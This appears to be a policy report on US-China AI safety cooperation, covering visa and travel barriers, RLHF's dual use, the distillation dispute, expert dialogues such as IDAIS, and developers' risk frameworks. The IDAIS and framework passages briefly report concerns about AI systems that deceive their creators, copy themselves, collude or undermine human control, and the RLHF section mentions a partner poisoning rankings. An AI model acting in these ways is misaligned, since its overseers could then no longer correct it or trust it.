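People who attend conferences differ from those who don't, which makes it hard to tell what a conference achieves. Researchers could get around this problem after August 2012, when a hurricane forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting, which about 3,000 people usually attend, at less than 48 hours' notice. The programme was already complete, so they knew who would have been there and which papers those people would have presented.

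*Lost in the Storm* (Campos, Leon and McQuillin, 2018) compared people who would have attended a cancelled conference with participants in a rival conference that took place. In its data on 17,467 academics, the cancellation reduced a person's likelihood of writing an article with another participant by 16%. Times Higher Education's article *Lost in the storm* puts the loss at 76 papers, or about one for every forty people who would usually have come.

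Two of the three economists, Leite Lopez de Leon and McQuillin (2018), also studied what happened to the papers themselves, using 29,142 articles in the published version. According to the abstract of an earlier version, *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, presenting a paper brought it 15 to 17 extra downloads within two years and raised its likelihood of being cited by five percentage points. The advantage was permanent. The downloaded papers were already online, so the conference must have helped people find them or given people a reason to read them.

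This is some of the best evidence that meetings matter, because nobody chose who would miss out. But it covers only political scientists, who lost a single conference and could meet again the following year. A Chinese researcher who needs official approval for every trip may miss conferences year after year. AI researchers also find papers through social media and code-sharing sites, which probably makes any one conference less important to them.

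### Fellowships, staff moves and joint tests

None of the studies above covers AI safety, where one way of bringing people together is the mentoring fellowship. MATS, a programme based in Berkeley and London, pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers for about three months. A mentor can steer a newcomer away from a hopeless experiment, or insist on another week of work before accepting a negative result, much as the Russian physicist did in Glasgow. It is unknown whether newcomers could learn the same things as quickly from papers, but the programme is designed on the assumption that they could not.

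Visa rules affect applicants to these fellowships unevenly. A Chinese student already at Berkeley can often join one under existing permission to work. A graduate of Beihang University who applies from Beijing may be barred by Proclamation 10043 if the fellowship requires an exchange-visitor visa. Some programmes also set their own immigration requirements. In 2025, for example, Anthropic required its fellows to have permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. Fellowships in London are an alternative for people excluded only by American rules.

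People who move between AI companies and evaluators probably carry the most sensitive know-how, because they know how a company tests its models in private, including what it tried and abandoned. Geoffrey Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of UK AISI. Paul Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI, founded a non-profit whose staff tested models for dangerous abilities, and then joined the American government institute that later became CAISI.

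All of those moves took place within the US-led bloc. Even abolishing visa rules would do little to produce similar moves between the blocs, because American government agencies employ almost no foreign citizens and Britain vets people for sensitive posts. A company in either bloc would also hesitate to show its unreleased models to someone who had just left a rival country's leading laboratory.

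In a joint test, evaluators from several countries run the same tests and compare their results. An international network of government AI safety institutes held its first in November 2024, using an open model from Meta. The network's members include Singapore, Japan and the European Union, but not China. Joint tests can reveal settings that one team considers too obvious to write down, such as whether a model may use the internet. They need little travel, since each team can work in its own country and send the others its records. The main barrier for Chinese evaluators is that China is not in the network, which is a political decision and could change without any new visa rule.

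A visit would still help when two teams get different results and can't work out why, so the relevant rules are those for short trips. China's travel approvals could do more harm here than the American rules on students, because the approvals apply to people who already have the know-how.

### Whether remote work can replace travel

AI safety is unusually well suited to remote work. Evaluators can share a screen, run the same code and read the same test records, though these methods don't help with physical skills such as hanging a crystal from a thread. Programmes such as SPAR provide mentoring in alignment research entirely online. Even the laser builders did a good deal by telephone. One American laboratory had an exceptionally detailed article with scale drawings and part numbers, but its staff still rang the authors first, and the call led them to make the electrodes from graphite instead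 of aluminium.

Other studies suggest that remote contact is a partial substitute for meeting in person. Cai and colleagues cite research finding that BITNET, an early computer network between universities, increased the number of collaborations but did little for their quality. They also cite a comparison finding that new subway lines improved the quality of research more than online communication did. The people in both studies could also meet in person, so neither study shows what happens when scientists can only communicate remotely.

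The pandemic stopped travel almost everywhere, and video calls became routine. Ganguli and MacGarvie report that research on COVID-19 still became less international after 2020. They suspect that politics was part of the reason, as relations between the United States and China were deteriorating at the same time, so the pandemic is not a clean test of whether video calls can replace travel.

Remote work is probably much better for keeping a relationship going than for starting one. The AI scientists who were still writing papers with American-based colleagues ten years after moving to China presumably worked with them mostly remotely. But those partnerships began with years in the same place, and video calls may not produce many new ones.

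Online meetings don't avoid every barrier either. A video call needs no visa, but export controls can apply to what people say or show on it. An American professor who worries that giving a talk in Beijing will attract suspicion may worry just as much about a weekly call with a Chinese laboratory, which leaves a more regular record.

### Papers and people by type of safety knowledge

Personal contact matters most when readers don't know the work exists, can't tell which details are important, or must decide whether to believe a result they can't repeat. In the table, "AI" marks evidence from AI research, "other fields" marks evidence carried over from other sciences or patents, and "inference" marks a judgement that no study has tested directly.

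| Type of safety knowledge | Papers, code and open models | People and meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods with published steps | Usually enough if an open model is available (AI) | Would save some trial and error (inference) |
| Public benchmarks | Enough to run the test; shared records can reveal unstated settings (AI) | Joint tests would reveal such settings sooner (inference) |
| Awareness of the other bloc's work | Available to all, but foreign readers overlook much of it (other fields) | Moves and conferences bring new readers (other fields) |
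| Getting a model's best performance | Checklists help, but methods transfer poorly between models (AI) | Probably the better route, by analogy with lasers and sapphire (inference) |
| Knowing when to believe a low score | Shared test records expose some errors (AI) | A week of joint work may teach how long to keep trying (inference) |
| Trust in a foreign result | Strong if readers can repeat it on the same open model (inference) | Can come before anyone has repeated it, and could be misplaced (other fields) |
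| Unpublished company methods | Nothing to read | Staff moves are the main lawful route, though secrecy rules limit them (inference) |
| Choosing which problems to work on | Research agendas give a general direction (inference) | Mentors can judge a particular project (inference) |

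## The security case for barriers

Governments most want to protect the know-how that depends most on personal contact. American officials argue that a researcher who travels between the United States and China can carry trade secrets as easily as safety methods. In Proclamation 10043, President Trump justified the visa ban by asserting that Chinese authorities use some graduate students and postdoctoral researchers as "non-traditional collectors of intellectual property". Chinese officials also worry about what their own engineers might disclose. In 2025 they advised AI experts to avoid the United States. According to the Wall Street Journal, they feared that the travellers might reveal confidential details of China's progress or that American authorities might detain them as bargaining chips.

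The best-documented American case is Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019. In 2022, while a Chinese start-up was trying to recruit him, he began copying files about the chips, hardware and software that Google uses to train large models. He uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government. Ding is appealing the trade-secret convictions.

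The case shows that an insider can take information that no outsider could learn from a paper or a finished model. But Ding had worked at Google for years before the thefts and moved the files over the internet, so limits on new students or conference trips would not have stopped him. A ban on hiring Chinese citizens would have stopped him, but it would also have excluded a large part of the American AI workforce. The files were about computing infrastructure, not alignment or evaluation.

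### A safety method that improves the product

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks in working on AI safety with a rival. The work could advance dangerous capabilities worldwide, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information about other strategic technology, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. Their example of a safety method that also advances capabilities is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually works like this:

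1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains a model to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each new request, and people rank them.
3. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict the rankings.
4. The first model practises on more requests, and reinforcement learning pushes it towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

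If the reward model gives answer A a score of r_A and answer B a score of r_B, the predicted probability that people prefer A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A two-point lead means an 88% chance of being preferred. The formula isn't specific to safety, so the model learns whatever people prefer, whether that is refusing dangerous requests or writing working code. In OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, people preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3 even when GPT-3 was over 100 times larger. A company that shared the method to make a rival's models safer would also have given the rival a much better product.

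Judged by the four risks, RLHF looks roughly like this:

| Risk | How far RLHF carries it |
|---|---|
| Advancing capabilities worldwide | High when the method was new, since it made models more useful for most tasks |
| Helping a rival catch up | High for unpublished improvements, low for the basic method, which both sides have |
| Exposing sensitive information | Low, unless the people ranking answers are experts on weapons or critical infrastructure |
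| Giving a partner the chance to do harm | Moderate, since a partner who supplies rankings could slip in misleading ones |

The basic RLHF method is no longer worth guarding because it is already public. For the claim that RLHF serves both purposes, Bucknall and colleagues cite *Safe RLHF*, a 2023 paper from Peking University. Its researchers trained separate scoring models for helpfulness and harm, then made the main model as helpful as possible while keeping harm below a limit. They built on published American work, though one senior researcher, Yaodong Yang, had also earned his doctorate in London. The case for secrecy is much stronger for refinements that companies still keep secret, but a barrier can protect those only until someone publishes or rediscovers them.

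### Why verification and protocols look safer

Bucknall and colleagues apply the four risks to four areas of research and conclude that verification and shared protocols are easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluation.

Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. The inspector needs to confirm only what the other side has already declared. Asking a company what data it used could expose a secret, but checking whether it used a dataset it has named requires only a yes or no. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. An inspector who counts chips in a data centre may still notice how the building is guarded, and a partner who helps design the checking tool could build in a way to cheat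 it. Developing the tool in public and paying outsiders to find its flaws would make cheating harder.

Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting model weights. Drafting them mostly means writing down what both sides already know, and nobody needs access to anyone else's models. The greater danger is political, because governments and companies often push for standards that favour themselves.

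Shared infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. Computers bought for safety experiments can also train a dangerous model. Testing software is an exception. Government institutes have already used British and Singaporean testing platforms in a joint exercise.

Evaluation raises the most serious concerns. A technique for testing the limits of a model's abilities can also improve those abilities. For example, telling models to "think step by step" improved their answers on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. To mark tests of weapons-related abilities, testers must know the right answers, and their choice of questions can reveal which steps in making a weapon they consider difficult. A precise score also gives anyone trying to build a dangerous model a target. Rivals could still cooperate on less sensitive tests, such as whether a model produces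 false or biased statements, or on keeping test questions out of training data.

These ratings are judgements, and they cover only risk, because Bucknall and colleagues leave the benefits of each area to later research. Protocols look safe largely because they contain little that either side doesn't already have, which also limits what anyone can learn from them. Personal contact probably helps most with elicitation, the craft of getting a model's best performance, but this is also among the most sensitive things to share. If a government allowed contact only on the safest topics, much of the loss that barriers cause would therefore remain.

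### The distillation dispute

In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation is common and legal, and the safety researchers in Beijing and California who trained small models on R1's reasoning used it too. But *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, in breach of the American companies' terms. The agencies call this the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew.

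The agencies say that DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions. This discrepancy doesn't refute the general accusation, but it is a reason for caution about the specifics.

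The Chinese commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. It accused Washington of trying to preserve a monopoly in computing power and data, and threatened countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The foreign ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). In private talks in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments, according to a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models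 had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

Limits on movement do almost nothing to prevent distillation, because every route the agencies describe is remote. Companies send requests through programming interfaces, cloud providers, chains of proxies and subscriptions shared by whole teams. In one case Reuters found, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model further. This required an account but no visa. The same is true of the military researchers in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), who trained Chinese defence systems on American models' output.

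A supporter of barriers can reply that distillation makes it more important to guard people. Copying a leading model's answers doesn't reproduce all of its abilities, and it reveals little about chip design or how a company runs a huge training job, which is the kind of information Ding took. This is a fair argument for protecting staff with access to those secrets, but a weak one for stopping a student who has never seen them.

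The agencies' remedies could also hinder safety research. The agencies advise American companies to watch for suspicious prompts and heavy use by new accounts, and to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. An outside evaluator who sends thousands of harmful requests from a new account could easily look like a distiller. If the company then altered the answers without notice, the evaluator would publish results that don't reflect the answers ordinary users get.

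### What barriers cost the side that imposes them

Critics object first that barriers frighten many people who pose no risk. American scientists of Chinese descent published less after 2016 even if they had no Chinese co-authors or grants. A barrier that works partly through fear cannot exempt an alignment researcher whose work is entirely public.

Barriers can also drive talented researchers to China. The classic case is Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology. American officials withdrew his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties, kept him in the country for five years, then let him leave for China, where he led the development of its missiles. *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, published by the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, argues that today's returnees are strengthening China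 in AI and semiconductors. Many return for better jobs, however, so barriers are only part of the cause.

Historically, about 90 of every 100 Chinese researchers who came to the United States for doctorates stayed. If a broad visa ban kept out all 100, the country would lose 90 long-term workers to prevent 10 from taking their training home. The ban would benefit the country only if the average returnee did more than nine times as much harm as the average stayer did good. If 28 in 100 go back, the share The Economist found among Chinese authors with foreign graduate degrees, the threshold falls to about 2.6. Security officials would point out that one well-placed thief can do more harm than hundreds of honest colleagues do good, but this favours controlling access to the most valuable secrets over excluding whole groups. A returnee who brings home a better way to test models may also make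 both countries safer.

A third reply is that contact shows each side what the other is doing. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control official in Beijing, defending official AI talks as "how we get visibility into where China is going". The United States probably loses more visibility than China does when contact falls, because Chinese researchers read far more American work than American researchers read Chinese work. But Chu also spoke of understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Defending contact in those terms may persuade Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to keep its engineers at home.

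### Narrow exemptions

The two governments have already agreed to cooperate on a few topics. On 20 September 2026, less than two weeks after the distillation accusations, American officials proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents that threaten national security. They kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Within a week the two sides had agreed to set up a channel (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). In November Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Both agreements resemble the shared protocols that Bucknall and colleagues considered relatively safe, but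 neither helps researchers move between the two countries.

The Quincy Institute proposes a broader approach called "smart openness", in which the US and China would do joint research with safeguards, building on the science agreement they renewed in December 2024. The renewed agreement requires reciprocity, closer tracking of data and a way to settle disputes. But the State Department said at the time that it covered only basic research and would not support critical and emerging technologies, a category in which the US government includes AI. The agreement would therefore need to explicitly include AI safety research.

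Neither government appears to have proposed a safety exemption from its visa or travel rules, so the last three rows of the table describe possibilities rather than existing plans.

| Exemption | What it would need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | A shared definition of an incident, named contacts, and willingness to admit failures | Moves warnings between officials, not know-how between researchers |
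| "Smart openness" | Explicit inclusion of AI safety, and funding on both sides | The current agreement was written to keep critical technologies out |
| Visas for listed safety topics | A narrow list, expert review of each project, and a promise not to treat approved work as suspicious later | Applicants could relabel ordinary AI work as safety |
| Pre-approved meetings | Advance permission from both governments, and an agreed agenda | Helps established researchers more than students |
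| Protected access for outside testers | Checks on identity, and a guarantee of unaltered answers | Distillers could pose as testers |

Defining safety would be the hardest part of writing a visa exemption for safety researchers. A list of exempt topics as broad as ETO's definition would cover a lot of ordinary AI research. A list limited to verification and protocols would be easier to defend, but few researchers work on those topics. RLHF research could qualify under both lists or neither, depending on what behavior the applicant meant to reward.

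An exemption also depends on the other side's rules, since a DeepSeek engineer can't use an American visa if Beijing refuses permission to travel. People also wouldn't rely on an exemption if they expected a later administration to investigate them for using it. During the China Initiative, the US government investigated researchers whose Chinese collaborations were lawful.

### What would show that barriers are worth it

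Supporters would need to identify harm that a particular barrier prevented. For Proclamation 10043, investigators could compare the rate of proven theft among students who entered the US before 2020 from the universities it is thought to cover with the rate among other Chinese students in the same fields. If the rates were similar, the proclamation would be barring the wrong people. Convictions alone would be a poor measure, since the FBI finds more cases where it looks harder.

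Another test is whether barriers slow a rival down. Suppose Chinese developers took 12 months to match unpublished American methods and 4 months to match published ones, and after a new barrier these delays rose to 18 and 5 months. The difference-in-differences estimate of the barrier's effect would be 6 − 1 = 5 months. The study should focus on secrets that a model's answers don't reveal, because distillation could otherwise hide the effect. Fewer joint papers would not count as a benefit. The Quincy Institute reports that US-China papers on advanced neural network applications fell by 54% over a decade, but anyone could have read those papers.

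The security benefits of barriers have to be weighed against the researchers lost, the safety methods adopted late and the testing errors that a foreign colleague would have caught. Even with good figures for all of these, people could disagree about how much each matters. Someone who thinks an American lead gives developers time to be cautious will put a high value on delaying China by five months, but a safety method that arrives five months late will matter more to someone who expects a serious accident in either country to harm both.

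Some of the evidence for barriers may be classified, and agencies may know of thefts they have chosen not to disclose. Governments could let independent researchers with security clearance examine the cases and publish how many involved AI, how many depended on someone crossing a border, and how many the existing rules would have stopped.

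## How shared safety norms form and whether they last

American and Chinese experts can agree on what makes an AI model dangerous even while their governments argue over visas and trade secrets. That agreement can become a safety norm only if people who took no part in the discussions act on it. The experts first need to identify the same problem, describe it in terms that mean the same in both languages, and trust what they tell one another. Each group must then persuade companies and officials at home.

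### Lessons from pollution and nuclear weapons

The political scientist Peter Haas set out the standard account of this process in a 1992 essay on "epistemic communities", networks of experts whose knowledge governments treat as authoritative. Members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, and standards of evidence, and they want similar policies. Haas argued that they have the most influence when leaders face a technical problem they don't understand, and that experts gain this influence largely by taking advisory posts and government jobs. He had seen this in the Mediterranean, where governments backed stricter pollution controls once marine scientists had gained influence in their ministries. Even Algeria, which had at first suspected that the rules would hold back poor countries' industry, came to support them.

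Emanuel Adler applied the idea to nuclear weapons in the same year. He traced arms control to American strategists and scientists of the late 1950s, who argued that two nuclear powers could both be safer if they limited their weapons. They came to see missile defences as dangerous, because a well-defended country might strike first and its rival would build more missiles to get through. Some of these experts joined or advised the Kennedy administration. Soviet scientists heard their arguments at the Pugwash conferences, unofficial meetings that began in 1957. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected the case against missile defences, but five years later the two countries signed a treaty that strictly limited them.

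Soviet leaders had to change their minds about what was in their interest, and the experts' argument probably helped. But governments may still adopt experts' norms only when these suit their interests. Missile defences were expensive and unreliable, and Moscow feared that American ones would soon be better than its own. Adler accepts part of this objection, since in his account politicians choose which experts to listen to. The end of the norm fits the objection better than its adoption does. The United States wanted missile defences again by 2002 and withdrew from the treaty, which had lasted 30 years.

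Scientists also helped work out how to tell whether the other side was secretly testing bombs. In 1986 American seismologists set up instruments near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, under an agreement between an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Two years later the governments measured each other's explosions in the Joint Verification Experiment, which Bucknall and colleagues say helped advance arms control agreements. The 1986 project was possible only because Soviet officials let the seismologists in.

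Experts have more people to persuade about AI than they did about nuclear weapons, which a few officials controlled. Dozens of companies build advanced models, and a norm that both governments accept could still fail if one company finds it too expensive to follow.

### Five meetings and their statements

The closest AI equivalent to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, convened the first dialogue with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The Safe AI Forum, which runs the series, describes itself in *Our mission* as an American non-profit, and it accepts no money from corporate AI laboratories.

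The International Dialogues on AI Safety website covers the first four sessions, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* covers the fifth.

| Session | Main content of the statement | Signatories on the website |
|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Countries must coordinate safety research and governance | 20 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Nobody should develop AI that can copy or improve itself unaided, seek power, deceive its creators, or enable cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction | 25 |
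| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety is a "global public good"; states need emergency agreements, proof of safety from developers, and research on verification | 33 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Some systems already undermine their creators' control; governments should require safety tests and agree on red lines they can verify | List incomplete |
| London, 2026 | People could lose control of increasingly autonomous AI | Not listed |

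The statements have become more specific about enforcement. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* sets out the Venice proposals, under which developers would have to show their own country's authorities that a model won't cross the Beijing red lines. Countries could deny market access to developers who didn't comply.

Most of the signatories are academics. The chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing, and a researcher at Anthropic signed in Venice. The website lists nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba or DeepSeek. The scientists presented their statement to senior Chinese officials in Beijing and again in Shanghai. The website doesn't mention a similar meeting with American officials.

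The Singapore Consensus is broader and less political. Its first edition, in 2025, had 88 signatories from 11 countries and set priorities for research rather than limits on what companies may build. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* followed a two-day meeting in Singapore in May 2026. Its contributors include staff of Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, so it involves industry much more than IDAIS does.

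The *International AI Safety Report* contributes most to a shared understanding of AI risks. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated experts to advise Bengio and colleagues on the 2026 edition. The United States is not listed among the nominators. The panel gives technical feedback and does not endorse policies, which makes it easier for rival governments to take part. Chinese experts also use the report. Liu and Yuan (2026, *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*) discuss its findings for a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University (2026, *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*) uses its warnings about cyberattacks and biological misuse to argue for talks with Washington.

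### Agreeing on words

The longest-running channel is the dialogue between the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and a security research centre at Tsinghua. It began in October 2019 and has met twelve times, bringing together nearly 40 experts. In August 2024 the two institutions published a glossary that puts American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side, and they updated it in January 2026. In China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a student prize essay, Yaqi Li argues that the glossary is more precise than anything the US government has produced, but points out that no mechanism carries its definitions into American technical standards.

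The Singapore Consensus glossary gives each term a single definition, which is easier for testers to use. It defines control, for example, as monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed. The Brookings-Tsinghua method is better at exposing disagreement, because two officials can see when they use the same word for different things.

Neither glossary seems to have influenced the leaders. After their September 2026 summit, the White House announced that the two governments had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The Singapore glossary reserves artificial superintelligence for AI that can do any cognitive work far beyond human level. An official who refers to a "super intelligence incident" could therefore mean a failure of any AI system or only of an extraordinarily powerful one.

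### The same people in many rooms

A small group of people connects these channels. The IDAIS website lists 47 people who signed at least one of the first three statements. Twenty of them signed more than one, and 11 signed all three, including the two founders of the Safe AI Forum. Seven of the 14 members of the 2026 Singapore steering committee had signed at least one of the three, and an eighth, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the Shanghai session.

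| Person | IDAIS | 2026 Singapore steering committee | 2026 *International AI Safety Report* | Another role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Yes | Yes | Chair | Co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI |
| Andrew Yao | Yes | Yes | Yes | Prominent in China's AI safety network |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Yes | Yes | Yes | Former president of Baidu |
| Stuart Russell | Yes | Yes | Yes | Founded an AI safety centre at Berkeley |
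| Xue Lan | Yes | Yes | – | Advises China's State Council |
| Zeng Yi | Yes | – | Yes | Served on a UN advisory body on AI |

The overlap means that many participants already know each other and can speak more frankly than strangers, much as the Glasgow physicists came to trust their Russian colleague by working beside him. But it also means that a list of five channels overstates how many independent groups agree, because the same people, such as Bengio and Yao, may sign several of the documents.

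Earlier freedom of movement helped create this circle. Yao earned two doctorates in the United States and taught at Princeton before moving to Tsinghua in 2004. Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan also earned doctorates in the United States and worked there for years, but Zeng Yi earned his in Beijing. Yao turns 80 in December 2026, and his successors will come from a generation in which fewer of the best Chinese students go abroad. The current dialogues could therefore continue for years before the lack of shared experience starts to affect them.

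Go-between organisations may partly replace such personal histories. The best example is Concordia AI, whose founder, Brian Tse, had been affiliated with an AI governance centre at Oxford. One Concordia AI staff member was a lead writer of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, and others helped to run the process. Concordia AI also co-wrote the Shanghai AI Laboratory's safety framework with the laboratory, so it helps to draft both international agreements and the Chinese documents that apply them.

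The Safe AI Forum has a similar role on the American side. In March 2026 its researchers met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare how the two countries regulate advanced models. Two of its staff and Bengio co-wrote the paper by Bucknall and colleagues on which topics rivals could work on together. Their analysis of the risks is careful, but they have a stake in its conclusions.

The host country also affects who needs permission to travel. Chinese and American citizens can both make short visits to Singapore without a visa, so a Chinese engineer needs at most permission to leave China. Holding two of the five IDAIS sessions in China removed the need for that permission, but the Americans needed visas.

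There is no public record of anyone missing a safety meeting because China refused permission to travel. Someone from Alibaba took part in the Singapore process in May 2026, when the travel approval requirement had reportedly been in force for months and covered some Alibaba staff. That person either did not need approval or received it. Nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Z.ai is among the contributors. Staff at those companies may have been refused permission, but they may equally have been busy or uninterested, and organisers rarely publish who declined an invitation.

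### Adoption at home

The Chinese members of the circle have gained influence much as Haas described. A small group of Chinese scientists began to worry about AI safety in the late 2010s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In February 2025 several institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a loose network that represents China in discussions with foreign safety institutes. CnAISDA gave prominent positions to Yao, Xue and Fu Ying. Fu, a former vice foreign minister, has signed several IDAIS statements and led the Chinese side of the Brookings dialogue in its early years.

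That July the network hosted the first main session on safety at the World AI Conference, China's largest AI gathering. AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* reports that Zheng Nanning, an expert who had briefed the Politburo in April, warned there that people could lose control of self-improving AI systems. China also released an action plan with detailed safety proposals, though it was unclear how the plan would be implemented. The members' closeness to the state helps their ideas spread, but it also makes foreigners wonder whether a Chinese colleague is giving a personal opinion or an official one.

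American participants have the opposite problem. Foreigners have less reason to doubt their independence, but Li argues that the Americans belong to different professional circles from the people who brief Congress on AI, most of whom work on security and competition with China.

Companies on both sides have made similar promises. In May 2024, 16 AI companies, including Zhipu, signed commitments in Seoul to assess severe risks and publish safety frameworks. In December, 17 Chinese companies signed commitments to many of the same practices, such as attacking their own models to find weaknesses. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out the resemblance at the time.

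Promises are easy to make, so a better test of shared norms is whether developers do the same things. OpenAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory both published results in July 2025, so they can be compared at the same stage of the technology. The table compares OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and its report on ChatGPT agent, a model that can use a computer, with the laboratory's framework and first risk report.

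| Point | OpenAI | Shanghai AI Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | The same, plus persuasion, deception, self-copying and collusion between AI systems |
| Lower threshold | "High": safeguards before release | Yellow line: stronger safeguards and controlled release |
| Upper threshold | "Critical": safeguards during development as well | Red line: suspend development or release |
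| Result for biology and chemistry | Treated the model as "High" as a precaution | Could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line |
| Outside testing | British and American government institutes tested the model and found flaws | The laboratory's own staff did the tests, mostly on other developers' models |

The two had adopted the same basic norm. Both named specific dangerous abilities, tested for them and decided in advance what should follow from a bad result. They reached similar conclusions about biology within weeks of each other. The largest difference in coverage was persuasion, which OpenAI had just removed from the abilities it tracks under its framework, while the Shanghai laboratory placed most models past the yellow line for it.

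The consequences differed much more, because OpenAI controlled its model and could add filters before releasing it. The Shanghai laboratory was mostly testing models that other companies had already released, some as publicly downloadable weights that nobody could recall. The laboratory could use its report to warn people about those models but could not impose safeguards on them.

Both organisations have since tested newer models, so the comparison doesn't show how close they are now. The Shanghai laboratory is also a state-backed research institute and probably the most safety-minded of China's large developers. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba had published a comparable framework by the end of 2025. Z.ai, with Concordia AI, put its name to one in November 2026, after the Seoul deadline of February 2025.

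American companies have moved further on outside testing. By May 2026, five of them had agreements for CAISI to evaluate models before release, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). These agreements are voluntary, whereas China requires testing before release for chatbots offered to the public, though its regulators mainly check for different things.

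### Two meanings of a safe model

Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Under technical guidance from 2024, a developer must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The first category of unacceptable content is political, including incitement to subvert state power. The developer must also prepare a separate list of questions the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them.

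American testers count some of the resulting behaviour as a defect. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models. A Chinese developer therefore can't fully satisfy both governments. The American government has its own, much narrower content rules. A July 2025 order requires federal agencies to buy only models that are "ideologically neutral".

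This disagreement needn't prevent cooperation on the dangers in the table, since testing whether a model can help make a virus involves no political opinions. But it limits what a phrase like "safe AI" can mean in a joint statement. Both governments could sign a promise to test models for safety and then test for quite different things.

Western governments have also moved away from the word "safety". Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December the international network of such institutes dropped "safety" from its name. Li interprets this as a change of purpose, from addressing a risk that countries share to maximising one country's advantage. The British change is nearly invisible in Chinese, because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

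The institutes' work changed less than their names did. The British institute still studies alignment, and CAISI signed three of its five company agreements after the renaming. In February 2026 the network agreed on evaluation principles covering reproducibility and transparency, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). Its members were still debating what information to share.

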